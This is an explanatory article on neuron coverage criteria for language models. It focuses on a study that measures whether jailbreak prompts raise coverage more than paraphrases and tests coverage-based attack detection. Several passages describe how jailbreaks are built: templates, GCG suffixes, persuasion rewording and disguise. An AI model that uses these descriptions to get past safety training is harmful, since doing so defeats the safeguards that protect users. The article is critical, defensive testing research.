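# Neuron and layer coverage criteria tested on large language models

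## What coverage measures in a language model

A coverage criterion for a neural network is a rule for calculating how much of the network a set of test inputs exercises, based on the internal activity they cause. Software engineers adapted the idea from code coverage, a long-standing check on how thorough a test suite is, and from 2017 onward applied it mostly to image classifiers. Since 2024, several groups have computed the same numbers on open language models, usually to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse to write. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found that jailbreak prompts raise coverage more than rewordings of everyday prompts do, and proposed using the difference to detect attacks, choose which tests to run first, and generate new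 tests.

### Code coverage and fuzzing

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes at the program's decision points, such as the two ways an "if" can go, that at least one test triggers. Both are useful because a test can't expose a bug in a line it never runs. Some standards for critical software require 100% statement coverage, including the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C at two criticality levels (cited in *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018). But a test suite can run every line and still miss an input for which a line gives the wrong answer.

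Coverage can also guide fuzzing, which means testing a program with large numbers of randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs, changes them at random and runs the program on the results. It reports any input that crashes the program. If an input reaches new code without causing a crash, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes.

Suppose a program checks its first three bytes one after another and crashes only when all three have particular values. Guessing all three at once succeeds about once in 16.8 million tries. A fuzzer that keeps inputs that pass each check and builds on them needs a few hundred guesses per byte, or more if it must also find the right byte to change. An input that passes the first check is worth keeping even though it causes no failure, because the crash lies further along the same path.

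Code coverage does not carry over directly to neural networks, because a network runs more or less the same code whatever its input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz* that a network is basically a chain of matrix multiplications, and the branches in the underlying software depend mostly on the sizes of the matrices and very little on their values. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed measuring coverage of neurons instead of code.

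### What there is to cover in a transformer

A language model first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information across tokens, and an MLP layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both layers add their output to what came in. With $h_i$ for the vectors entering block $i$:

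$$h'_i = L_{attn}(h_i) + h_i, \qquad h_{i+1} = L_{mlp}(h'_i) + h'_i$$

After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

A network's activations are the numbers it produces internally for a particular input. A neuron here means one coordinate of a layer's output. Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models Zhou and colleagues tested, has 32 blocks, and each layer in them outputs 4,096 numbers per token, which makes 262,144 neurons counting both kinds of layer. The fifteen networks in the DeepXplore experiments had 132,057 neurons in total.

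Studies differ in which values they count and at which tokens. Zhou and colleagues score attention layers and MLP layers separately, mostly at the last token of the prompt, because only that token's vector can draw on the whole prompt. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, also count values inside the layers, such as the intermediate result between the MLP layer's two matrix multiplications, and average each neuron's value over all input tokens. A neuron coverage of 0.5 therefore means something different in each study.

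Developers of chat models add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for a convincing anonymous death threat. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around this training. Some wrap the request in a template or an elaborate set of instructions. Others, such as those from the GCG method, append a string of odd-looking characters that a search procedure has tuned against the model.

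The experiments on language models use several kinds of prompt. An ordinary prompt is an everyday request ("What is the capital of France?"), and a paraphrase is a rewording of one ("Name the capital city of France."). A plain harmful prompt asks for something harmful directly, and an attack prompt asks for it through a jailbreak. The model fails on an attack prompt only if it complies.

### The criteria

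Write $N$ for the set of neurons, $S$ for a set of prompts and $\varphi(x,n)$ for the output of neuron $n$ on prompt $x$. Neuron coverage (NC), from DeepXplore, is the share of neurons that exceed a threshold $T$ on at least one prompt:

$$NC(S) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in S,\ \varphi(x,n) > T\}|}{|N|}$$

DeepXplore describes neuron coverage in words as the number of unique neurons that the test inputs activate, and this is the definition in general use. The formula printed beside it has "for all $x$" instead of "there exists", so, read literally, it would give lower coverage as tests accumulate. Pei and colleagues illustrate coverage with a toy network of eight neurons, in which a picture of a red car activates five, for a coverage of 5/8, or 62.5%.

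They suggested a threshold such as 0, because a neuron whose output is zero has no influence on the neurons after it. That fits networks whose neurons switch off at zero but fits a transformer layer poorly, because the layer's outputs can be negative, and a large negative number changes the running vector as much as a large positive one without crossing the threshold. There is also no obvious value for $T$. Zhou and colleagues set it by experiment, at 0.1, 0.25, 0.75 and 50 for their four models. NC can also rise very quickly. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random images of handwritten digits brought a digit classifier close to 100%.

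One remedy is to ask more of each neuron. Ma and colleagues proposed k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), which begins by recording the lowest and highest output of every neuron over the training data. The tester cuts that range into $k$ equal intervals, $I^n_1$ to $I^n_k$ for neuron $n$, and counts how many the prompts have visited:

$$KMNC(S,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \exists x \in S,\ \varphi(x,n) \in I^n_i\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

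KMNC is hard to use on language models because its first step is to run all the training data to find each neuron's activation range. Zhou and colleagues left it out because this would take too long; the internal states for just 8,000 prompts took up 5.2 terabytes. Ren and colleagues, who worked with models fine-tuned for specific tasks, kept it.

Ma and colleagues' other idea was to forget absolute values and look at rank. Let $top_k(x,i)$ be the $k$ neurons with the largest outputs in layer $i$ on prompt $x$, and $l$ the number of layers. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that have ever made their layer's top $k$:

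$$TKNC(S,k) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in S}\bigcup_{1 \le i \le l} top_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) is the number of distinct combinations of top neurons across all layers:

$$TKNP(S,k) = |\{(top_k(x,1),\dots,top_k(x,l)) : x \in S\}|$$

Neither needs a threshold tuned to the scale of the model. But each prompt contributes only one pattern to TKNP, so the count can't exceed the number of prompts. In a deep network it tends to reach that limit, and TKNP then measures little more than the number of inputs. In DeepGauge, 5,000 ordinary images gave 4,999 patterns on the image classifier ResNet-50 with $k=1$. Adding 5,000 adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the classifier, raised the count to as many as 9,998.

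TensorFuzz coverage (TFC) uses whole activation vectors. Odena and Goodfellow (ICML 2019) store the activations of earlier inputs and count a new input as new coverage if the Euclidean distance from its activation vector to the nearest stored one exceeds a threshold $L$. The TFC of a set of prompts is the number of clusters this rule creates. They point out that storing every new vector would be useless, because almost any input produces activations slightly different from all earlier ones. TFC therefore depends heavily on $L$, which Zhou and colleagues had to raise from 5 for their smallest model to 1,000 for their largest.

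The count can also depend on the order of the inputs. For example, if $L = 1$ and a single neuron outputs 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in that order, there are two clusters, because 0.6 is too close to 0 to start a new cluster but 1.2 is not. If 0.6 comes first, there is only one cluster, because 0 and 1.2 are both too close to it.

The newest of the five criteria Zhou and colleagues used is neural coverage (NLC), which Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, developed and presented at the ICSE conference in 2023. Their complaint about the older criteria is that thresholds throw away most of what a neuron does, and that neurons in a layer work together, so that scoring each one separately misses the point. An "unactivated" neuron still affects the result, whereas a statement that doesn't run does not. NLC therefore drops the threshold and uses the spread of the outputs.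 For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, it adds up the absolute values of all the variances and covariances of the neuron outputs over the test set, divides by $m_l^2$, and sums over layers:

$$NLC(S) = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |cov(n_i,n_j)|$$

This measures variety more than coverage, and adding tests can lower it, which is odd for a coverage score. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, give an example with one neuron. Outputs of +10 and −10 for two inputs have a variance of 100. Adding two more inputs with outputs +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

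Yuan and colleagues noticed this, so they update the score only when it rises. The score then depends on the order of the tests. Adding ±5 and then ±10 gives 25 and then 62.5, while adding ±10 first gives 100, which doesn't change when ±5 is added. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. They also found that one layer can dominate the sum. NLC has no maximum, so no score means that testing is complete. On the same 1,500 ordinary prompts, Zhou and colleagues' attention-layer scores range from about 2,400 for their smallest model to about 89 billion for their largest.

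### Four neurons and three prompts

Here is a layer with four neurons and made-up outputs for an ordinary prompt, a paraphrase of it and an attack prompt.

| Prompt | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B (paraphrase) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C (attack) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Under NC with $T = 0.5$, prompt A activates n1 and n4, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. Prompt B activates the same two neurons, so coverage stays at 50%. Prompt C activates n3, which raises coverage to 75%. Neuron n2 never crosses the threshold. Ideally, a criterion would behave this way, with coverage rising for the attack (C) but not for the paraphrase (B).

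With TKNC at $k = 1$, the top neuron is n1 for A, n4 for B and n3 for C, so coverage rises from 25% to 50% to 75%. The paraphrase adds as much coverage as the attack because a small shift in two outputs changed which neuron ranked first. The two also add equally to KMNC, where dividing the range 0 to 1 into four intervals gives running counts of 4, 7 and 10 out of 16 for the three prompts.

The favorable result for NC also depends on the threshold $T$. If $T$ is raised to 0.75, only the top neuron of each prompt counts, so NC also goes from 25% to 50% to 75%. TFC depends on $L$ in the same way. The distance between A and B is 0.3 and C is more than 1.1 from both, so $L = 0.5$ gives two clusters and $L = 0.2$ gives three.

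### Set coverage, coverage gain and activation profile

In statements like "attack prompts have higher coverage", the word "coverage" can mean three different quantities. The first is the coverage of a *set* of prompts, which all the formulas above define. The second is the coverage *gain* of a prompt $x$, which is the amount it adds to the coverage of a base set $S$: $C(S \cup \{x\}) - C(S)$, where $C$ is any of the criteria. The third is an *activation profile*, which describes what one prompt alone does inside the network. It could be the full list of activations or something shorter, such as the number of active neurons in each layer.

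In the example with $T = 0.5$, the set {A, B, C} has a coverage of 75%. The attack prompt adds 25 percentage points to the coverage of {A, B}, the largest gain once A is in the set. But it activates one neuron, while each harmless prompt activates two. So an attack can raise coverage while activating fewer neurons than an ordinary prompt, as long as it activates at least one that the set has not already covered.

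A prompt's gain also depends on which prompts were added before it. If a second attack, D, uses the same template as C and also activates only n3, its gain is zero when it is added after C. If D is added first, it gains 25 points and C gains nothing, although neither prompt's activations have changed. For NC, TKNC and KMNC, a prompt's gain can only shrink or stay the same as the base set grows, since every neuron or interval counts once. For NLC without the patch, the gain can be negative.

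This makes group results hard to interpret. If adding 500 attack prompts to a base set raises coverage by 15%, each prompt may add something new, or a handful may account for nearly all of the increase while the rest repeat them. The second case would be expected if many of the prompts share a template.

### What each use requires

Detection means deciding whether a single incoming prompt is an attack. It needs a signal that is available for one prompt at a time, either the prompt's profile or its coverage gain over a fixed base set, and that differs between attacks and harmless prompts. The harmless prompts have to include unusual ones, such as long instructions, role-play and requests in odd formats. If attacks stand out only because they are long and strangely worded, a detector will also flag harmless prompts with those traits.

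False alarms matter a lot when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless prompts. Then about 98% of its alarms are false. However, the signal a detector uses doesn't need to be related to failure, since an attack that the model refuses is still an attack. Detection doesn't strictly require coverage either. Zhou and colleagues' detector uses a profile of how many neurons are active in each block's attention layer.

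Test prioritization orders existing prompts so that those likely to expose failures run first, which helps when a tester has more prompts than time to judge the answers. The coverage score has to rank failures above non-failures among the candidate prompts, so the problem depends on which prompts are in the pool. If the pool mixes attack prompts with paraphrases of ordinary ones, separating the two may be easy but is of little use, because the tester usually knows which dataset each prompt came from. If the pool contains only attack prompts, the score has to separate those that will work from those the model will refuse, and a gap between the average scores of attacks and paraphrases is no evidence that it can.

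Kim and colleagues point out that in ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a full suite of routine tests that triggers none. Measuring coverage at the last prompt token does save some work, because the model has to read the prompt but not write an answer, and nobody has to judge anything.

Coverage-guided generation is the method closest to fuzzing and has the most demanding requirement. The generator mutates prompts and keeps those that raise coverage as parents for the next round. This beats keeping parents at random only if a coverage gain from a prompt that has *not* failed predicts failures among its descendants. In Odena and Goodfellow's design, a mutated input joins the pool of parents if its coverage is new, and joins the list of findings if it meets a separate test for the error the user is looking for. In the three-byte program, coverage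 gains are guaranteed to be linked to the crash, because the program can crash only after passing the checks. There is no such guarantee in a network, because every neuron computes something on every input and no neuron controls access to a bug as an "if" controls access to a crash. Coverage gains might still predict failures statistically, but that would have to be measured.

Studies of image classifiers had already disputed the link between coverage and fault finding. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues doubted that raising neuron coverage was a meaningful goal for generating tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that coverage-driven methods did worse than gradient-based methods. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*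 (2019) argues that earlier successes in finding faults probably came from searching for adversarial inputs, not from the high coverage that accompanied the search.

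## Five criteria on ordinary, paraphrased and jailbreak prompts

Zhou and colleagues tested five coverage criteria in a study posted in August 2024, revised in April 2025 and included in that year's program of ICSE, a software engineering conference. Coverage rose more for attack prompts than for paraphrases on most of the criteria, though the size of the gap varied a lot between models. The cause of the gap is hard to determine because attack prompts differ from paraphrases in subject, length and format, and possibly in what they get the model to do, and the experiment mostly doesn't separate these differences.

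### Clustering the hidden states

Before computing any coverage, Zhou and colleagues used 200 prompts of each kind to check whether different kinds of prompt leave Llama-2-7B-Chat in visibly different internal states. The ordinary prompts came from Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of everyday instructions, and GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases. The plain harmful prompts came from the widely used AdvBench list. They made the attack prompts by appending GCG suffixes to plain harmful prompts.

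*Cluster Analysis Experiment*, the study's companion page, describes how the researchers clustered the prompts' hidden states. For each prompt, they recorded the last token's vector as it left a block, after the attention and MLP layers. They normalized the data so that every coordinate counted equally, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces thousands of coordinates with the few directions along which the data vary most. They then ran k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest cluster average. They did this at blocks 4, 9, 16 and 31 of the model's 32. They concluded that the hidden states distinguish the kinds of prompt effectively, and so expected coverage to differ too.

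Clusters like these show that the groups differ, but not necessarily in harmfulness. More mundane differences could also produce them. Alpaca-GPT4 and AdvBench have different authors, who phrase things differently, and the GCG prompts end in gibberish, roughly where the measurement took place.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of control that would help here. They trained simple classifiers on the last token's vector to tell harmful prompts from everyday ones, with accuracy above 98% on datasets that included AdvBench and Alpaca. They then had GPT-4o turn the harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still labeled 63% to 92% of these as harmful, depending on the model and dataset, and the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites overlapped in PCA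 plots. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, accuracy rose again to between 82.7% and 100%.

When Wang and colleagues asked the models to classify prompts, they told harmful prompts from harmless ones with at least 96.5% accuracy. So the models do contain information about harm. But one would expect two datasets to separate neatly whether or not harm was the reason.

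### Four models and seven test suites

The coverage experiment uses models of very different sizes, and two of the criteria needed a separate setting for each.

| Model | Developer | Blocks | Trained as a chat assistant | NC threshold $T$ | TFC distance $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Meta | 12 | no | 0.1 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Meta | 32 | yes | 0.25 | 50 |
| Pythia-12B | EleutherAI | 36 | no | 0.75 | 500 |
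| Gemma-2-27B-it | Google | 46 | yes | 50 | 1,000 |

Zhou and colleagues chose the NC thresholds "for the best performance", without saying what they counted as performance. If they picked the threshold with the widest gap between attack prompts and paraphrases, part of NC's gap comes from that search. They don't mention checking the threshold on a separate set of prompts. This is less of a concern for TKNC, because they used $k = 10$ for every model. For TKNP, they used $k = 1$ throughout.

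The ordinary prompts again came from Alpaca-GPT4 and include requests such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". GPT-4 paraphrased the first 500 of them. The harmful prompts came from a new source, *JailBreakV*, a dataset that Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built to test whether jailbreaks made for text-only models also work on models that accept images. They started with 2,000 harmful requests in 16 categories, such as malware and fraud. To turn these into attacks, they inserted them into 78 jailbreak templates shared online, ran GCG, reworded them using 40 persuasion techniques, and disguised them with veiled wording or with a story about someone accused of a crime and acquitted.

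That produced 89,940 attack prompts, and Luo and colleagues kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. At least roughly nine in ten of those belong to a class they call Template, which covers the shared templates and GCG. That share is inferred from their success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which were 82.3% for Template prompts, 62.3% for persuasion, 54.1% for disguise and 80.5% overall. The overall rate would be lower if the other methods made up much more than a tenth of the set.

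Each entry in the dataset pairs an attack prompt with the plain request behind it, and Zhou and colleagues used both. The attacks in the coverage experiment were mostly templates, while those in the clustering experiment were all GCG suffixes.

The experiment used seven test suites. The base suite has 1,500 ordinary prompts. Three larger suites each add 500 prompts of one type to the base suite, either paraphrases, plain harmful prompts or attack prompts. The other three have the same additions but only 1,000 ordinary prompts, which keeps them the same size as the base suite.

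The researchers set three requirements for a good criterion. Coverage should rise little when a tester adds paraphrases, since those are redundant tests. It should rise a lot for attack prompts, since those can trigger abnormal behavior. Both results should hold reliably on models of different size and design. The researchers expected plain harmful prompts to cause a moderate rise but did not require it, because the outcome depends on each model's safety training.

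The requirement about attack prompts is easier to meet than it sounds. A criterion that rises for any unfamiliar text would pass.

### What happened when the suites grew

The table shows the average growth in coverage across the four models after adding 500 prompts to the base suite. Coverage is measured at the last token of each prompt, and growth is relative to the base suite's coverage.

| Criterion | Attention: paraphrases | Attention: plain harmful | Attention: attack | MLP: paraphrases | MLP: plain harmful | MLP: attack |
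|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 3.16% | 6.23% | 15.23% | 0.93% | 2.40% | 2.96% |
| TKNC | 7.50% | 11.31% | 17.37% | 6.38% | 11.01% | 15.17% |
| TKNP | 33.02% | 24.58% | 32.99% | 28.00% | 32.60% | 48.83% |
| TFC | 24.09% | 23.33% | 45.88% | 20.73% | 29.44% | 35.65% |
| NLC | 2.77% | 1.65% | 44.03% | 2.28% | 0.90% | 3.92% |

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,500 ordinary prompts push about 51% of the 131,072 attention-layer neurons above the NC threshold at least once. Adding 500 paraphrases raises the number of covered neurons by 3.20%, or about 2,100, while adding 500 attack prompts raises it by 18.87%, or about 12,600. In the attention layers of every model, both NC and TKNC grew at least 1.9 times as much for attack prompts as for paraphrases.

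In the attention layers, TKNP barely distinguishes paraphrases from attack prompts, because almost every prompt produces a new pattern and no prompt can add more than one. Even with $k = 1$, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attention layers allow $4096^{32}$ possible patterns. The 1,500 ordinary prompts gave 1,500 patterns, 500 paraphrases added 495 and 500 attack prompts added 499. Any 500 new prompts would add about a third, whatever they were about. In the same model's MLP layers, the ordinary prompts gave only 533 patterns. Paraphrases added 113 to those and attack prompts added 483, so TKNP can distinguish the two groups where prompts often share a pattern.

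TFC has a related problem that does not show in the average. On Gemma-2-27B-it, the base suite of 1,500 prompts produced 65,116 clusters in the attention layers, so the count must run over all 46 layers. If every prompt started a new cluster in every layer, the total would be 69,000, and the base suite already reaches 94% of that. Paraphrases then added 31.00% and attack prompts 32.43%, both close to the one third that any 500 new prompts would add. Llama-2-7B-Chat shows almost no gap either, at 24.90% against 25.33%. The favorable average comes from Pythia-12B (12.91% against 41.80%) and especially OPT-125M (27.56% against 83.97%), where the base suite had just 156 clusters. A larger distance $L$ might fix the problem on Gemma, so the fault may lie more in the setting than in the criterion.

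NLC's average growth is large, but it varies too much between models to be dependable. Attack prompts raised it by 108.73% on OPT-125M, around 31% on both Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it, and 5.07% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where paraphrases had raised it by 2.03%. Zhou and colleagues report a variance of 0.20 across these four growth rates, which makes the standard deviation about 45 percentage points, slightly more than the average growth. They chose NC and TKNC, whose variance never exceeded 0.01, as the most effective criteria.

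NC and NLC lose most of their gap in the MLP layers. Some of the NC result is a ceiling effect, because ordinary prompts already activate 93% of Pythia-12B's MLP neurons. Its coverage could grow by at most about 7.5%, and attack prompts added 1.10%. But OPT-125M and Gemma-2-27B-it had nearly half their MLP neurons left to cover, and attack prompts still added only 6.34% and 1.54%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, plain harmful prompts added 2.85% and attack prompts 2.84%. TKNC kept much more of its gap, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat it separated attack prompts from paraphrases more widely in the MLP layers than in the attention layers.

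### Suites of equal size

Coverage tends to rise as a suite grows, so adding 500 attack prompts to a suite doesn't show whether they raise coverage more than 500 other prompts would, including 500 more ordinary ones. No suite in the experiment has 2,000 ordinary prompts, but the three suites of 1,500 allow a similar comparison because each replaces 500 of the ordinary prompts and leaves the size unchanged.

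| Change in attention-layer coverage after replacing 500 ordinary prompts | NC | TKNC |
|---|---|---|
| with paraphrases | −4.04% | −5.60% |
| with plain harmful prompts | −0.10% | −0.99% |
| with attack prompts | +10.67% | +5.57% |

Replacing ordinary prompts with plain harmful ones barely changed NC on average. It rose by 3.99% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and fell slightly on the other three models, so requests for malware or fraud activated about as many new neurons as further everyday requests did. Attack prompts activated clearly more, at least in the attention layers. In the MLP layers, NC fell by 0.49% on average when attack prompts replaced ordinary ones, so the small gain from adding attack prompts there was no larger than 500 ordinary prompts would have produced.

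It is somewhat unclear what the paraphrase suite contains, because Zhou and colleagues describe it in two ways. They write that it replaces 500 ordinary prompts with paraphrases of those prompts. Taken literally, that would leave 1,500 different requests and no redundancy to find. They also write that the suite has fewer unique requests than the base suite, which is true only if the paraphrases reword prompts that stayed in. The second description fits the suite's purpose. If the first is right, the 4.04% fall would probably mean that GPT-4's paraphrases are less varied than the original prompts.

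The equal-sized suites also undermine NLC's apparent success with paraphrases. NLC rose only 2.77% when paraphrases were added to the base suite, so Zhou and colleagues counted it among the criteria that meet the first requirement. However, it rose by 0.73%, rather than falling, when paraphrases replaced ordinary prompts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ordinary prompts had already saturated NLC within the first 1,000. A simpler explanation is that NLC measures spread, which need not grow with the number of samples, so adding 500 new ordinary prompts would barely change it either. If so, NLC's small response to paraphrases can't be used to find redundant tests.

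### Attack prompts against plain harmful ones

Plain harmful prompts are a stricter baseline for attack prompts than paraphrases are. Here is how NC grew in the attention layers of each model.

| Model | Paraphrases | Plain harmful | Attack | Attack minus plain harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1.94% | 3.60% | 7.94% | 4.3 points |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.20% | 10.37% | 18.87% | 8.5 points |
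| Pythia-12B | 4.78% | 7.54% | 24.07% | 16.5 points |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 2.70% | 3.40% | 10.05% | 6.7 points |

The gap exists on all four models, but the set of plain harmful prompts probably contained fewer than 500 distinct prompts. TKNP is useless as a criterion here, but it can be used to count distinct prompts. On OPT-125M and Llama-2-7B-Chat, 500 plain harmful prompts added exactly 370 new patterns to the 1,500 of the base suite, and on Gemma-2-27B-it they added 368. Paraphrases and attack prompts each added nearly 500 on these models. Three unrelated models are unlikely to merge almost the same number of different prompts, so it is much more likely that about 130 of the 500 are exact repeats. This fits the construction of JailBreakV, where many attack prompts start from the same plain request, so a sample of 500 pairs will include some plain requests several times.

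Repeated prompts add nothing to NC, so the comparison is between about 500 distinct attack prompts and about 370 distinct harmful ones. Each further prompt tends to add less coverage than the one before, so 500 distinct harmful prompts should add at most 500/370, or 1.35, times what 370 added. Even at that upper limit, the NC gaps would be about 3.1, 4.9, 13.9 and 5.5 points, in the order of the table. The same correction could erase the TKNC gap on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Plain harmful prompts raised TKNC by 14.95% and attack prompts by 19.74%, and the correction could take the harmful figure to 20.2%.

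A switch from refusing to complying can't be the main reason for the gap in NC between plain and jailbreak prompts. A chat model refuses the plain request and complies with the wrapped one if the jailbreak works, so this explanation predicts a large gap in models with safety training and a small one in models without it. But Pythia-12B has the largest gap even though it had no safety training and never learned to refuse. OPT-125M, which also had no safety training, has the smallest.

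Zhou and colleagues use Pythia-12B's weak alignment to explain a different anomaly. In its MLP layers, plain harmful prompts raised TFC and NLC more than attack prompts did (25.11% against 22.34% for TFC, and 1.25% against 0.73% for NLC). They suggest that this is because the model may answer harmful questions that it should refuse. That could be right, but it is hard to square with the attention-layer results, where plain harmful prompts and attack prompts differ more in Pythia-12B than in any other model. If answering harmful requests raises coverage, one would expect the two kinds of prompt to give similar results in both the MLP and attention layers of Pythia-12B.

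### Subject matter or packaging

According to Zhou and colleagues, attack prompts activate neurons that everyday prompts don't because they involve different knowledge domains. Harmful requests deal with subjects that everyday requests don't, such as weapons or fraud, so they should draw on other parts of the network.

Subject matter can't explain the difference in coverage between jailbreak prompts and plain harmful prompts, because JailBreakV builds every attack prompt from a plain request on the same subject. At most, subject matter explains the coverage that plain harmful prompts add, which for NC in the attention layers averages 6.23% out of 15.23%. The suites of equal size suggest that it explains even less, because plain harmful prompts added no more than ordinary ones would have.

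The template around the request could instead explain the result. Jailbreak templates are usually much longer than a prompt like "Give three tips for staying healthy", and they contain things that everyday requests rarely do, such as invented characters, lists of rules and threats about what happens if the model declines. The last token's vector depends on the whole prompt, so several hundred words of role-play instructions could make it unusual whatever the request is. The last token may also differ, since some templates continue after the request.

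Packaging would also explain why the gap appears in models without safety training, because text with unusual packaging is unfamiliar to any model. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with both base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Their classifiers were 99% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, but only 33% to 47% accurate on AdvBench when they had not trained on it. These results come from classifiers trained on plain harmful prompts, so they don't transfer directly to coverage of jailbreaks, but they make it plausible that a prompt's form can cause a large difference in activations.

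Packaging doesn't obviously explain why OPT-125M's gap is a quarter of Pythia-12B's either, although the models' different thresholds may account for much of that difference. Subject and packaging could also interact, with a template having more effect around a harmful request than around a harmless one. The data don't rule this out.

### The missing controls

Zhou and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of prompt harmfulness and packaging. These are the average neuron coverage (NC) gains in the attention layers.

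| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 3.16% (paraphrases) | 6.23% |
| Inside a jailbreak | not measured | 15.23% |

To fill the empty cell, a tester could put harmless Alpaca requests in the templates behind the 500 attack prompts, so that a role-play persona is asked for the capital of France, for example. If these prompts also raised NC by about 15%, the criterion would be responding to the templates and not to harmful content. If they raised it by 3%, the templates would not explain the 15% increase. A result in between would show how much the templates and the harmful content each contribute. The experiment would only require running another 500 prompts through models that Zhou and colleagues already had set up, with no new attacks and no judgment of the models' answers.

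Jailbreak templates are both long and strange. Comparing them with ordinary prompts of the same length, such as a request to summarize a pasted news article, would separate the effect of length on coverage from the effect of strangeness.

It would also help to know how many templates the 500 attack prompts share. JailBreakV has 78 templates, so if most of the 500 prompts use these templates, each one appears about six times on average. Adding just one prompt per template and checking how much of the 15.23% remains would show whether the repeats contribute to it.

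The other gap is that Zhou and colleagues' setup for the coverage experiment includes no step to check whether the 500 attack prompts work on their four models, although they define attack prompts as prompts that trigger abnormal behavior. They rely on the dataset. Luo and colleagues did check responses, using Llama Guard, a classifier that judges whether a response is harmful, but only one of their eight models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, is also among Zhou and colleagues' four. The selected prompts succeeded on it 80.5% of the time, so if the 500 are typical, about 100 of them would have failed on that model.

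The success rate on the other three models is unknown. Luo and colleagues' figures give little basis for a guess, since the same prompts succeeded 92.7% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 38.6% on Qwen1.5-7B. "Success" probably means little for OPT-125M, because a model with 125 million parameters likely can't write usable instructions in response to most JailBreakV prompts. Its coverage still rose for attack prompts.

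Checking the answers would clarify the definition and also separate the 500 prompts into those that worked on a given model and those that failed. Both groups would consist of harmful requests in jailbreak form. If equal numbers of prompts from each group raised coverage by the same amount, the criterion would indicate a jailbreak attempt but not whether the model had resisted it.

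## Which layers and tokens show the difference

All the growth figures so far combine every block of a model and come only from the last token of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues also broke them down by layer type, block and token, which shows testers where to measure and gives some evidence about what the signal consists of.

### Relative coverage growth

To compare parts of a model, Zhou and colleagues use a number they call relative coverage growth (RCG). It is the coverage that 500 attack prompts add to the base suite, minus the coverage that 500 paraphrases add, divided by the base suite's own coverage:

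$$RCG = \max\left(\frac{C(S_{attack}) - C(S_{para})}{C(S_{base})},\ 0\right)$$

Here $C$ is any criterion, $S_{attack}$ is the base suite plus the attack prompts, and $S_{para}$ is the base suite plus the paraphrases. For NC in the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, attack prompts added 18.87% and paraphrases 3.20%, so RCG is 15.67%.

The RCG formula turns negative results into zero. In Pythia-12B's attention layers, for example, paraphrases raised TKNP by 33.31% and attack prompts raised it by 32.23%, so the RCG is zero instead of −1.08%. A zero can therefore mean either that both kinds of prompt raised coverage equally or that paraphrases raised it more.

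| Model | NC: attention | NC: MLP | TKNC: attention | TKNC: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 6.00% | 4.29% | 6.10% | 3.43% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15.67% | 2.16% | 11.65% | 21.09% |
| Pythia-12B | 19.28% | 0.76% | 10.46% | 6.99% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 7.35% | 0.89% | 11.32% | 3.67% |

NC separates attack prompts from paraphrases better in the attention layers than in the MLP layers of all four models. TKNC does so in three of them, but in Llama-2-7B-Chat its RCG is nearly twice as high in the MLP layers.

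Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention layers are the better place to measure, and suggest this is because attention captures dependencies across the whole prompt while MLP layers mainly combine local features. This explanation is weak because the vector entering an MLP layer already contains what the attention layers gathered from the rest of the prompt. It also doesn't account for the Llama-2 exception.

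Some of the difference arises because the same number of newly covered neurons counts as less growth where base coverage is higher. OPT-125M has a base NC of 0.37 in its attention layers and 0.53 in its MLP layers, so RCGs of 6.00% and 4.29% both correspond to newly covering a little over 2% of the neurons. On Gemma-2-27B-it, the TKNC figures of 11.32% and 3.67% both correspond to about 0.7% of the neurons.

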